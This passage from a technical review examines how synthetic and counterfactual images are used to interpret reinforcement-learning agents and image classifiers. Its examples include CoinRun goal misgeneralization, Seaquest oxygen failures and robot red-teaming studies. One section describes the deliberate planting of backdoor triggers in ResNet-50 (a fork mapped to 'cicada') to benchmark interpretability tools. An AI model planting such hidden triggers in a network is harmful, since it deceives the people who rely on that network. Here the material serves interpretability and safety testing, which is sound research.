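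The experiment also provides little evidence about synthetic images, because the researchers scored features as seen through real frames. Their main network had trained on many different levels, yet its synthetic images still looked like clouds. Varied levels may be enough to make features recognisable in real frames, but a readable synthetic image may need variety in the pixels. The researchers tried to provide this with randomly generated artwork, but the images were still not readable. They concluded that the hypothesis may need to account for what the task requires, since a network can still use simple shortcuts when the artwork varies.

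Consistent with this, Such and colleagues observed that the edge detectors in the first layers of their Atari agents were never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs. They suggested that Atari's simple graphics might be the reason.

### A coin detector in an agent that ignores the coin

Even features identified from real frames can suggest the wrong goal. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so running right and collecting the coin earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was moved, an agent trained on such levels generally ignored it and ran to the end. The network released by the CoinRun team behaved the same way in a similar test on a slightly different version of the game.

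The problem would have been easy to miss by counting coins, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position during training can correct the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. The cube drone's training had this kind of variety from the start, which makes it more likely that the good drone policy used the position of the dark area.

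### Attempts since 2024

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that computes synthetic images for the actions of a learned policy. The nearest recent example, Kirtas and colleagues' 2024 study of the pole on a cart, did not use images. As in drone research, most work starts from real observations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews 54 works that explain agents' actions and finds that saliency maps are the most common method.

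Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took this approach with an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. They displayed the network's feature maps on real mazes. The first layer's maps responded to walls, paths and corners, but deeper layers were harder to interpret. In the layers they could interpret, no feature map picked out the cheese. When they removed the cheese from a maze, the agent still moved up with a probability of over 80%, consistent with a habit of heading for the top right corner.

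*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used CoinRun, with five kinds of agents. It combines attribution maps with images that a second network reconstructs from a compressed version of each frame. Because each reconstruction starts from a real frame, it does not show what an agent would respond to most. Each agent trained on only 10 levels, far fewer than the thousands at which features became readable in the CoinRun team's work.

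Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) applied them to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and found some meaningful features, but fewer than expected from earlier work on language models.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features associated with success or failure in 500 rollouts of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that such features are easier to check in language models, whose outputs are readable words.

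*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, suggests another reason why maximising a hidden unit may mislead. It examines an agent that collects a blue key, a green key, a red key and then a gem, in that order, using a network based on the CoinRun team's five-layer design. The same feature maps responded to all four items, and the strength of the response indicated which one the agent was after. The agent normally went for the blue key first in 93% of runs, but when the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key first in 94%.

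A search for the strongest activation would show only one end of such a scale. If medium activity meant "green key", an image that maximised the activity would not show a green key. The network also marked places the agent still had to visit with strongly *negative* activity, so maximising that activity would move the image away from the pattern a researcher wanted to see.

### Why the cube drone's images may have been readable

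The cube drone's dark patches are unusually clear compared with these results. Pretraining on photographs may have helped in Kim and Chen's case, but it probably doesn't explain the cube drone's result, because that drone learned in a bare simulator. A shallow network alone doesn't explain it either, since the robot arms' networks had only two convolutional layers and their images were less clear. The explanations below are inferences that Luo and colleagues did not test.

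The first possibility is that the drone's shortcut happens to look like its target. In the invented coin detector, the search pushes the colour to its limit and produces a yellow cloud that doesn't look like a coin. If a drone policy responds to darkness on the left, the search would also push the left of the frame towards black, but a large black area looks like a nearby cube. The drone's image may therefore be readable even if its policy is no more sophisticated than the CoinRun network. To test this, researchers could retrain the drone to collect mid-grey cubes in a world that also contains lighter and darker blocks, so that the best shade for the policy lies between the extremes. If the images became unreadable while the drone still collected its cubes, that would support this explanation.

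The task is also coarse, since the drone only has to tell whether something is on the left, straight ahead or on the right, and a broad patch can represent that. A CoinRun agent has to time its jumps and tell several kinds of objects apart. A harder version of the drone task could reward dark cubes and penalise dark balls of the same size. If the drone learned to tell them apart but its image for "left" still showed only a dark patch, the image would omit something the policy relies on.

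A plain scene may help because few other patterns can raise an action's probability, but plainness is probably not enough, since Pong is also very plain and its synthetic images were only suggestive. Under the diversity hypothesis, a plain scene might instead make the images worse, because a bare simulator offers little variety. Researchers could test this by keeping the cubes and the task the same and adding textures to the ground and sky, first a fixed set and then a random set in each episode. The fixed textures should make the synthetic images worse if clutter spoils them, and the random textures should make them better again if variety helps.

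Blurring could have turned a fine pattern into a soft dark area. If Luo and colleagues used the same settings for the poor policy, blurring alone cannot have created the patches, because that policy's images were murky noise. Dai and colleagues also blurred their images and could not interpret the ones for the policy's outputs. Repeating the drone search at several strengths of blur, including none, and recording the action's probability each time would test the effect of blurring. If the patch disappeared without blur and the probability stayed as high, the patch would come more from the blur than from the policy.

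The drone's input and output were simple as well. Its policy received a single frame and had no memory, so the search did not have to fix any other input at an arbitrary value. Luo and colleagues also state their objective as a probability, and recomputing the images from the logits would show how much this helped. Giving the drone four frames at once, like the Atari agents, would show whether the patch stays in one place across the stack or breaks up into patterns of motion.

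The blur and logit tests need only the trained policy and a few minutes of computing, so it makes sense to run them first. The other tests require new training runs, with several for each condition because two policies trained the same way can learn different shortcuts.

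## Restricting the search to plausible scenes and checking the reading in action

Even with a different blur or objective, the search can still produce any arrangement of pixels. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Christian Rupprecht, Cyril Ibrahim and Christopher Pal searched only among images resembling frames from the agent's own games. In two cases, they also ran the agent to check their interpretation of the images.

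### Fooling images from an Atari agent

The first attempt at direct search, on a DQN agent, produced a fooling image, which got a high score from the network but looked nothing like the game. Total variation and Gaussian blur did not help, nor did random jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping.

Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that the agent's features are not complex enough to reconstruct a typical frame, which fits the CoinRun team's suspicion about shortcuts. They conclude that researchers cannot apply the usual techniques directly to agents trained by reward. This conclusion is too broad, because such a direct search produced the cube drone's dark patches, though on a much simpler task.

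### A generator trained on the agent's own frames

Their alternative is a learned prior, built from the agent's own experience:

1. The agent plays, taking a random action one time in ten, while the computer stores 10,000 frames.
2. An encoder network compresses each frame into a code of 100 numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the frame from the code.
3. Training reduces the errors in the rebuilt frames, above all where the agent is sensitive to them. It also reduces the difference between the agent's outputs on the real frame and on the rebuilt one.
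4. A further penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that a random code usually decodes to a plausible frame.
5. With all the networks fixed, the search starts from a random code and adjusts it until the decoded scene gets the response the user asked for.

The weighting in step 3 matters because small objects can decide a game. In Pong, suppose the ball covers four of the frame's 7,056 pixels and differs from the background by 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, which is no worse than getting every pixel wrong by an invisible 0.024. An ordinary autoencoder therefore has little reason to draw the ball. Rupprecht and colleagues use a weighted error instead, which amounts to

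Σᵢ wᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)², with wᵢ = |∂π/∂sᵢ| / Σⱼ |∂π/∂sⱼ|

where s is the real frame, ŝ is the rebuilt one, and wᵢ is pixel i's share of the agent's total sensitivity. If the ball's four pixels have half of that total, leaving the ball out now costs 0.5, while the faint error everywhere else costs about 0.0003.

The search then minimises

E(x) = T(agent's outputs on the decoded scene) + αR(x)

where x is the code, R(x) grows as the code moves away from the bell curve, and α sets the strength of this penalty. T is the target. To find a scene for "left", T is minus the agent's Q-value for left. Other targets look for scenes in which even the best action has a low Q-value, or in which the best and worst actions are as far apart as possible. The gap between actions is often the more useful target for a safety check, because it favours moments when a wrong choice is costly.

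### Playing through rebuilt frames

To check the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play while seeing only rebuilt frames. If the generator drops something an agent needs, the agent's score should fall. The scores below are averages over 20 runs.

| What the agent sees | Pong | Q*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| Frames rebuilt by the full generator | 14 | 31 | 109 |
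| Frames rebuilt with weighted errors only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| Frames rebuilt by an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 26 | 95 |

The full generator preserves whatever the agent needs in Pong, but in Q*bert the agent loses about half its score. If an object were missing from a generated Q*bert scene, that would therefore reveal little about the agent.

Even a perfect score is a limited check. The agent plays on rebuilt versions of frames that occur in the game, while the search looks for codes that produce an extreme response, and the generator may be less faithful for those codes. Training also rewards the generator when the agent responds correctly to a rebuilt frame, however the frame looks to people, so the generator could in principle learn to add faint patterns that affect the agent but that people overlook.

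Rupprecht and colleagues also tested whether the generator just reproduces its training frames. They compared each generated scene with its closest training frame and counted a pixel as different if its value differed by at least 25%. On average, 25% of the pixels were different. The share was above 20% in 73% of the scenes and above 30% in 16% of them. The scenes are not copies, but they may still show familiar situations, since moving a building slightly changes many pixels. In one Seaquest example, the training frame with the most similar score showed the submarine in a similar situation but with the enemies in different places.

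### Low oxygen in Seaquest

When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for Seaquest scenes with a high Q-value for each action, many of the scenes had a nearly empty oxygen meter. This makes sense for "up", because surfacing is the only way to survive. But these scenes also appeared for every other action, so the agent apparently predicted a good score for moving sideways even when it was about to run out of oxygen.

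They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface, and then ran several rollouts. In these, suffocation was the main cause of death, ahead of collisions with enemies.

The same visual content can support the opposite conclusion when the search has a different target. For a Seaquest agent trained with a different algorithm, ACKTR, a search for scenes with the largest gap between the best and worst outcome also produced scenes with low oxygen. Here the low oxygen suggests that the agent does distinguish surfacing from suffocating. A generated scene is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows exactly what the search maximised.

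The rollouts confirm that the agent fails to surface in time, but they do not show why. It may ignore the meter or respond to it too late. Redrawing the meter as full or empty in recorded frames and comparing the Q-values for "up" would distinguish these explanations, but Rupprecht and colleagues do not report doing so.

### Careless pedestrians

For the other case, they built a driving simulator in which pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They trained an agent there on images that coloured each object by type, such as road, car or person. Then they searched for scenes from which the agent expected little future reward. The 16 scenes they show contain other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none shows the agent's car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people is bad.

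To test this, they put the agent in a version of the simulator where people cross while looking at their phones, and it ran them over. The paper does not report how often.

The prediction is correct, but the missing scenes are weaker evidence about the agent than they seem. The generator was presumably trained on scenes with the same careful pedestrians, so its training data may include very few with a person directly in front of the car. If it cannot produce such scenes, they will be missing from the results even if the agent predicts a very low reward for them. Anyone who knew how the pedestrians behaved in training could also have guessed the outcome without computing an image. A useful control would be to run the search with the same generator on a second agent, trained among careless pedestrians. If near-collisions appeared among that agent's low-value scenes, their absence for the original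 agent would be stronger evidence.

Both cases are still stronger evidence than finding an image plausible, because the behavior observed could have contradicted the reading. The Seaquest agent could have died mostly from collisions, and the car could have stopped for the people with phones. When Kim and Chen traced a corridor in dotted lines, no later event could have shown them to be wrong. Counting deaths also does not require anyone to interpret a picture, so a researcher's expectations have less influence on the result.

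Another driving agent in the simulator was trained to go fast while avoiding pedestrians, and one of three random scenes for "brake" showed an empty road. Rupprecht and colleagues call this a flaw and note that unnecessary braking is a known problem in automated driving, but they report no rollouts showing that this agent brakes on empty roads.

### What a generator leaves out

A generator trained on the cube drone's frames would make the images clearer but could also make them more misleading. All the dark objects in those frames are cubes, so if the policy flies towards anything dark, the generator's only good way to produce darkness on the left is to draw a cube there. The developer would see a crisp cube and conclude that the policy recognises cubes. The direct search gave only a vague dark patch, which leaves open whether the policy responds to cubes or to darkness. A generator trained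 on CoinRun frames would probably turn a yellow cloud into a coin and so hide the shortcut.

Generators also leave out objects that do occur. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, found that small objects such as the shots in Space Invaders tended to disappear from their generated frames. Weighting errors by the agent's sensitivity helps only with objects that affect the agent in the recorded frames, so it can't help with a cue that never appears in them.

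### The smallest change that alters the action

Olson and colleagues generate frames for a narrower purpose than class visualization. They start from a real frame in which the agent takes one action and look for a *counterfactual state*, the most similar frame in which it would take a different action. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if a particular enemy were missing.

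The method must separate the parts of a frame that affect the action from the rest. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and training penalises it if another network can predict the agent's action from them. A generator then rebuilds the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because the 16 numbers contain little information about the action, the generator has to get that information from the probabilities, so changing the probabilities should change the relevant objects.

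To choose new probabilities, the computer searches near the agent's own internal state. If z₀ is a compressed version of that state for the real frame and a′ is the desired action, it minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z))

The first term keeps the new state close to the old one, while the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The generator produces the final frame from the resulting probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

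In the 2019 study, 30 non-experts in machine learning rated the realism of frames from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and counterfactual ones 4.00. After seeing ten counterfactual states, 15 participants rated their understanding of the agent higher than before, 8 rated it lower and 7 rated it the same, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) used a more objective task. They trained two Space Invaders agents that scored nearly the same, one normal and one that could not see its own ship, and asked participants to identify the flawed one. After watching both play, 17 of 30 participants identified it. After studying counterfactual states for both, 27 did, and 18 could also name the object it was blind to, which none had managed before. The clue was that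 the ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual states.

Another 30 participants saw real frames instead. For each original frame, the computer searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently and chose the most similar one from the agent's point of view. The number of correct answers fell from 19 to 14, which could be due to chance. Real frames are not necessarily better explanations than artificial ones. The retrieved frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as extra aliens, so participants could not tell which difference mattered.

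The task was easier than finding an unknown fault, because participants knew that one agent had a faulty sensor and chose the missing object from a list of four. Olson and colleagues also used a different setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its images more visible. The main clue was that the ship stayed in place, and the setting probably did not create this clue, because it encouraged larger changes.

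More surprisingly, most of these images do not make the agent take the intended action. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed images from Olson and colleagues' method back to five Atari agents, which took the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. Picking at random from the agents' five or six actions would match it 17% to 20% of the time. Huber and colleagues' own generator, which learns directly from frames labelled with the agent's action, succeeded in 46% to 70% of cases. The test put both methods at a disadvantage because it removed all motion, repeating a single frame four times where the agents normally receive four successive frames.

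Olson and colleagues' images mostly fail to change the action, yet they helped people find the flawed agent. Huber and colleagues suggest this is because the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects alone, which was enough to reveal an object the agent could not see. Understanding what an agent is trying to do is harder. In their own study, people judged which objects mattered most to three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. They scored 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's images and 1.65 with Huber's. Neither kind of image made them better at choosing the right agent for a given goal.

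### Edited scenes in 2025 and 2026

For image classifiers, diffusion models have become a major tool for making counterfactual images, according to *FiRe* (2026). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to agents trained by reward only in simple environments such as Atari games. Recent work on robots and cars mostly edits real camera images on instruction instead of searching for a scene that gets an extreme response.

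In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add people or objects to a robot arm's camera images and to change the lighting, the background or the height of the table. They then measured how far each edited image was from familiar ones inside the policy's network. The more often this distance was unusually large, the lower the success rate they predicted. They tested the predictions for two policies and twelve kinds of change in more than 500 trials with the real robot. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that a different table height would do more harm than a person standing nearby. The new height cut the actual success rate from about 65% to 10%.

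This approach cannot detect changes invisible to the camera, such as a heavier object. The edits are also imperfect. For example, when the generator changed the lighting, the shadows did not change.

A single edited image also does not show what happens after the robot moves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, uses a video model to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each movement, so the policy can act for eight seconds in an edited scene. In one simulated scene, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and observed the same behaviour, which makes the study the closest modern counterpart to the Seaquest and pedestrian checks.

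Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the video model ranked policies well but underestimated their success rates. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between results in its video model and in reality. But a video model can also generate events that would not really happen. In one of the Google DeepMind videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its model overestimated the value of actions unlike those in its training data. This is a serious problem for a safety test because unfamiliar actions may be the dangerous ones.

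Work on self-driving cars tests individual causes more directly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) adds or removes a pedestrian in real frames, separately changes the lighting, and measures how the planned route responds. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object named in a driving model's explanation and runs the model again. To judge whether the change in the planned path is large for that model, it compares it with the change caused by blanking the camera. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits the view with a diffusion model and records which internal features respond.

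These edits can only test causes that a person or a language model has proposed. A search through a generator can turn up a possible cause that nobody expected, but it can't confirm that cause. It makes sense to use the search to find a candidate rule and controlled scenes to test it.

### A test for the cube drone

The simulator that Luo and colleagues used would allow a direct test of their claim that a box on the left makes the good policy choose "left".

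To keep the search to plausible scenes, we can train a generator on about 10,000 of the drone's frames, including frames from flights with some random actions. We should check that the drone still collects its cubes when it sees only frames rebuilt by the generator. We can then start from 50 random input codes for the generator and adjust each one to make "left" more likely, keeping every result with its action probabilities, not just the clearest picture. We should also search the pixels directly, because the generator may turn any dark patch into a cube.

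Before building any test scene, the experimenter writes down the rule that the images suggest and what result would count against it. For example, the rule might be that a dark object on the left raises the probability of "left", whatever the object's shape. This rule is wrong if a pale cube raises that probability by at least half as much as a dark cube does.

The first check is to recreate a few of the generated scenes in the simulator. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.95 on the generated image but 0.40 on the recreation, it is responding to something the two do not share, and the rule needs revising. The second check uses contrasting scenes at 50 positions on the left, at different distances. Each position gets a dark cube, a pale cube, a dark ball and a pale ball of the same apparent size, each shown once in front of the horizon and once below it, for a total of 400 frames.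 Mirrored copies on the right and 50 views without an object bring the total to 850.

**Measure the probabilities.** The policy has no memory, so each frame needs only one forward pass, and there is no need to draw random actions. Suppose the average probability of "left" is 0.30 with no object in view and takes these invented values with an object on the left:

| | Cube | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.90 | 0.88 |
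| Pale | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Darkening the object adds 0.55 for a cube and 0.58 for a ball, while replacing a ball with a cube adds at most 0.05. These results are consistent with the rule and show that the policy is not recognising cubes. If the pale cube had scored 0.85, the rule would have been wrong, however convincing the dark patch looked. Comparing frames where the object is in front of the horizon with frames where it is below would show whether hiding the horizon also matters.

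The right-and-forward policy should be run on the same 850 frames. Since it never collects cubes on its left, its probability of "left" should stay low on all of them. If that probability rose as much as the good policy's, the measurement would not capture what makes the two drones fly differently.

If the rule holds in flight, the good drone should chase dark balls about as often as dark cubes and miss most pale cubes. Fifty flights with each object would be enough to detect a large difference. The recordings should include the path as well as the final result, to show any back-and-forth loops.

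## Controlled tests on image classifiers: do synthetic images inform people, and do networks treat them like real ones?

Kim and Chen interpreted their own synthetic images, as did Luo and colleagues, but neither team had a way to score its interpretation. In some experiments on image classifiers, people study synthetic images and then predict how the network will respond to a new photograph, and their predictions are scored against its actual response. Other experiments compare the activity that synthetic and real images cause inside the network.

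### Predicting a unit's response to a photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images activate feature maps in GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a feature map strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. One photograph came from the top of the feature map's activation range and the other from the bottom. With two choices, guessing would be right half the time. The references were either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or real photographs from ImageNet.

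In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than chance. When they answered correctly, they were 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With one strongly activating image as a reference, accuracy fell to 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't, and choosing feature maps for their legibility made no significant difference.

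Synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs that Borowski and colleagues included as a simple baseline. They anticipate the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, and answer that explanations of a network mainly concern its behaviour on natural inputs.

This answer is less convincing for a drone that will leave its simulator. The nine recorded frames with the highest probability of "left" would probably all show a dark cube on the left. People could then predict the policy's action on similar frames without knowing whether it responded to cubes or to darkness.

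The accuracies are also close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to make people perform as well as possible. A photograph from the middle of a unit's activation range would be harder to judge.

### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to. A synthetic image that contained only eyes would show that the unit responds to the eyes.

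*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this advantage by showing people two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. Each copy had a 90-by-90-pixel square covered, one where this reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

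The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed five groups of 50 who passed attention and effort checks. Each person completed 18 main trials. One group saw nine synthetic references, generated to differ from one another. The other four groups saw, respectively, nine photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and no references.

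Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. The synthetic images therefore added about one correct answer in 18 trials. Ignoring the references and always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Low effort by the online participants is unlikely to explain the small differences, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

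Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives did. The square had a fixed size and often could not cover one feature precisely, which may have hidden a small advantage. Results also varied much more between units than between kinds of reference, so an average near 67% includes some units that people understood well.

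This experiment tests something close to what a drone developer needs to know. After seeing the good policy's image for "left", a person should predict that covering the cube lowers the probability of "left" more than covering a piece of ground does. But many people would guess this without the image, because the cube is the only object in view. The right-and-forward policy would be a harder case, because its synthetic image for "right" suggested that a dark area mattered, while its heat maps suggested that the horizon did. Covering each in turn would show which one the policy depends on. Comparing people's predictions with those of a group that had seen no synthetic images would show how much the images helped.

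### Correct answers by elimination

People can pass a two-choice test without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the two test photographs shows corn, the other is probably correct. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They repeated the task with photographs as references, but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

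Elimination may therefore explain some of the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, and three of their participants said the weakly activating images were important. It cannot explain the 64% that people reached with a single strongly activating synthetic image, because they had no weakly activating references to help them rule out an answer.

The artefact also affects comparisons between networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the two-choice task and found that larger models, larger datasets and newer designs did not make individual units easier to interpret. ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, at 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when each score is measured from its own baseline. The broader conclusion is better supported, since Colin and colleagues also found no link between a model's performance and how well people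 understood its features.

In their own tests, participants either click where they expect a feature to respond in a new photograph or describe the feature in words, so they can't find the answer by elimination. With 377 participants and six vision transformers, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the scores don't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

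People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They described DINOv2's features most confidently, but that model had the lowest clicking score, and people agreed least in their descriptions of its features. A developer who finds a dark patch in an image for "left" easy to understand may therefore still misunderstand it.

### A fork in the image for "cicada"

Nobody knew how much GoogLeNet relied on the saxophone player, and viewers already expected to see one. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by planting the associations themselves. They retrained ResNet-50 on data that included a few images with a particular trigger and a wrong label, so the network learned to link the two. One planted association made the network more likely to classify photographs containing a fork as a cicada.

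A known trigger is a better test than plausibility because it provides a correct answer against which to check an interpretation. Nothing about cicadas suggests a fork, so viewers cannot guess the trigger from general knowledge. A realistic picture of a cicada could still fail the test because it would not help anyone discover the fault. Researchers can also compare methods on the same faults, using a score that does not depend on anyone's taste in pictures.

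The researchers planted 12 triggers. Four were small patches pasted into photographs, such as a smiley face. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as a jellybean texture, and four were objects that occurred naturally, such as forks and donuts. For each trigger, they made 100 images with each of nine methods and kept the ten that scored best. For each method, a group of 100 people saw its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people did the same with the images from all nine methods together.

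No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none generally worked for style triggers. The results for ordinary activation maximization depended on how the search represented the image. Searching over spatial frequencies, as Olah and colleagues did, showed no compelling sign of success. Maximizing the class's output was among the more successful methods when a small network, called a CPPN, computed each pixel's colour from its position. Casper and colleagues did not test searching over the pixels directly, which is the method Luo and colleagues used on their drone.

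The two other most successful approaches searched for a patch that would change the network's answer when pasted into many different photographs, rather than for a complete image. One made the patch with an image generator, and the other chose it from real pictures. This comes closer to showing what affects decisions on real inputs, because the rest of each photograph stays the same.

An image can fail this test without being wrong. The image with the highest possible score for "cicada" might just show a cicada, since the network still recognises those. But the test is easier than finding an unknown fault, because the participants knew that a trigger existed and had a list of options, and networks tend to learn planted associations strongly. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) made the task more realistic by keeping four triggers secret and asking entrants to guess them,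 but it still describes finding planted triggers as a basic sanity check.

### Static with 99.99% confidence

Soon after class visualization appeared, researchers began to doubt whether maximising images resemble anything a network normally processes. A year after Simonyan and colleagues published their class images, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the term "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm instead of following a gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class, changes a copy at random, and stores the copy if it scores higher than the current best for any class.

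The first tests used LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images with an error rate below 1%. In fewer than 50 generations, the algorithm produced images for every digit that looked like static but that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although confidence reached 99% for 45 classes. When a CPPN generated the images, making regular patterns more likely, the median rose to 88%.

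Nguyen and colleagues also repeated Simonyan and colleagues' gradient ascent, this time maximising the class probability, and got mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Regularisation made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence. A recognisable class image is therefore usually not the one the network scores highest.

Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to divide images among classes. It has to assign every possible image to some class, including the vast majority that look like nothing in its training data, and an image can be far from any real example and still be far from the boundary with another class. A drone policy also has to divide every image among its actions. Its three probabilities sum to one, so even when shown static, it must give at least one action a probability of a third or more.

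Many tiny pixel changes can add up to high confidence. Suppose a policy receives 784 pixels, and changing one pixel from black to white shifts the logit of "left" relative to each of the other two actions by 0.02. The search starts from a frame where all three actions are equally likely and moves every pixel by half the full range in the direction that favours "left". The logit of "left" then rises by 784 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 7.84 relative to each of the others, and its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.999. If the favourable directions vary irregularly from pixel to pixel, the resulting image looks like static.

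However, some fooling images are meaningful. The image for "starfish" contained the blue of water and the orange of the starfish, and many images for the digit 1 had vertical bars. Such an image may correctly show a feature that distinguishes a class, even if that feature would never persuade a person. The drone's dark patches could be such features.

The LeNet results suggest that a small network won't necessarily have clear images. LeNet is closer to a simple drone policy than AlexNet is, and it was easier to fool. It was still easy to fool after the researchers retrained it 15 times with an extra class for fooling images, whereas one round of this training lowered AlexNet's median confidence from 88% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that having more classes may make a network harder to fool, because an image for one breed of dog must also score low for all the similar breeds. An image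 for one of the cube drone's actions has to score low for only two others.

### Activity inside the network

A network can assign a synthetic image and a real one to the same class while processing them differently. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in the layers before the output. They used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten synthetic images for each of ten ImageNet classes. They then ran these and real photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activity in every layer.

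For each pair of images, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high when the same units are relatively active for both. They compared three averages: r_syn for a synthetic image and a photograph of the same class, r_same for two photographs of the same class, and r_diff for two photographs of different classes. In each layer, the similarity score is

(r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means synthetic images resemble those photographs only as closely as photographs of an unrelated class do. For example, if the average similarity to photographs of the class were 0.35 for synthetic images, 0.50 for other photographs of the class and 0.30 for photographs of an unrelated class, the score would be 0.25.

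In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to zero. There, an image computed for "cat" caused activity about as similar to the activity caused by a real cat image as an aeroplane image would. The score rose only in the last third, and this is weak evidence that the network treats the images like real ones, because the search had explicitly pushed the final output towards "cat".

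Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with baselines from two other sets of photographs, one with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still caused more similar activity than the synthetic images did, except in the last few layers.

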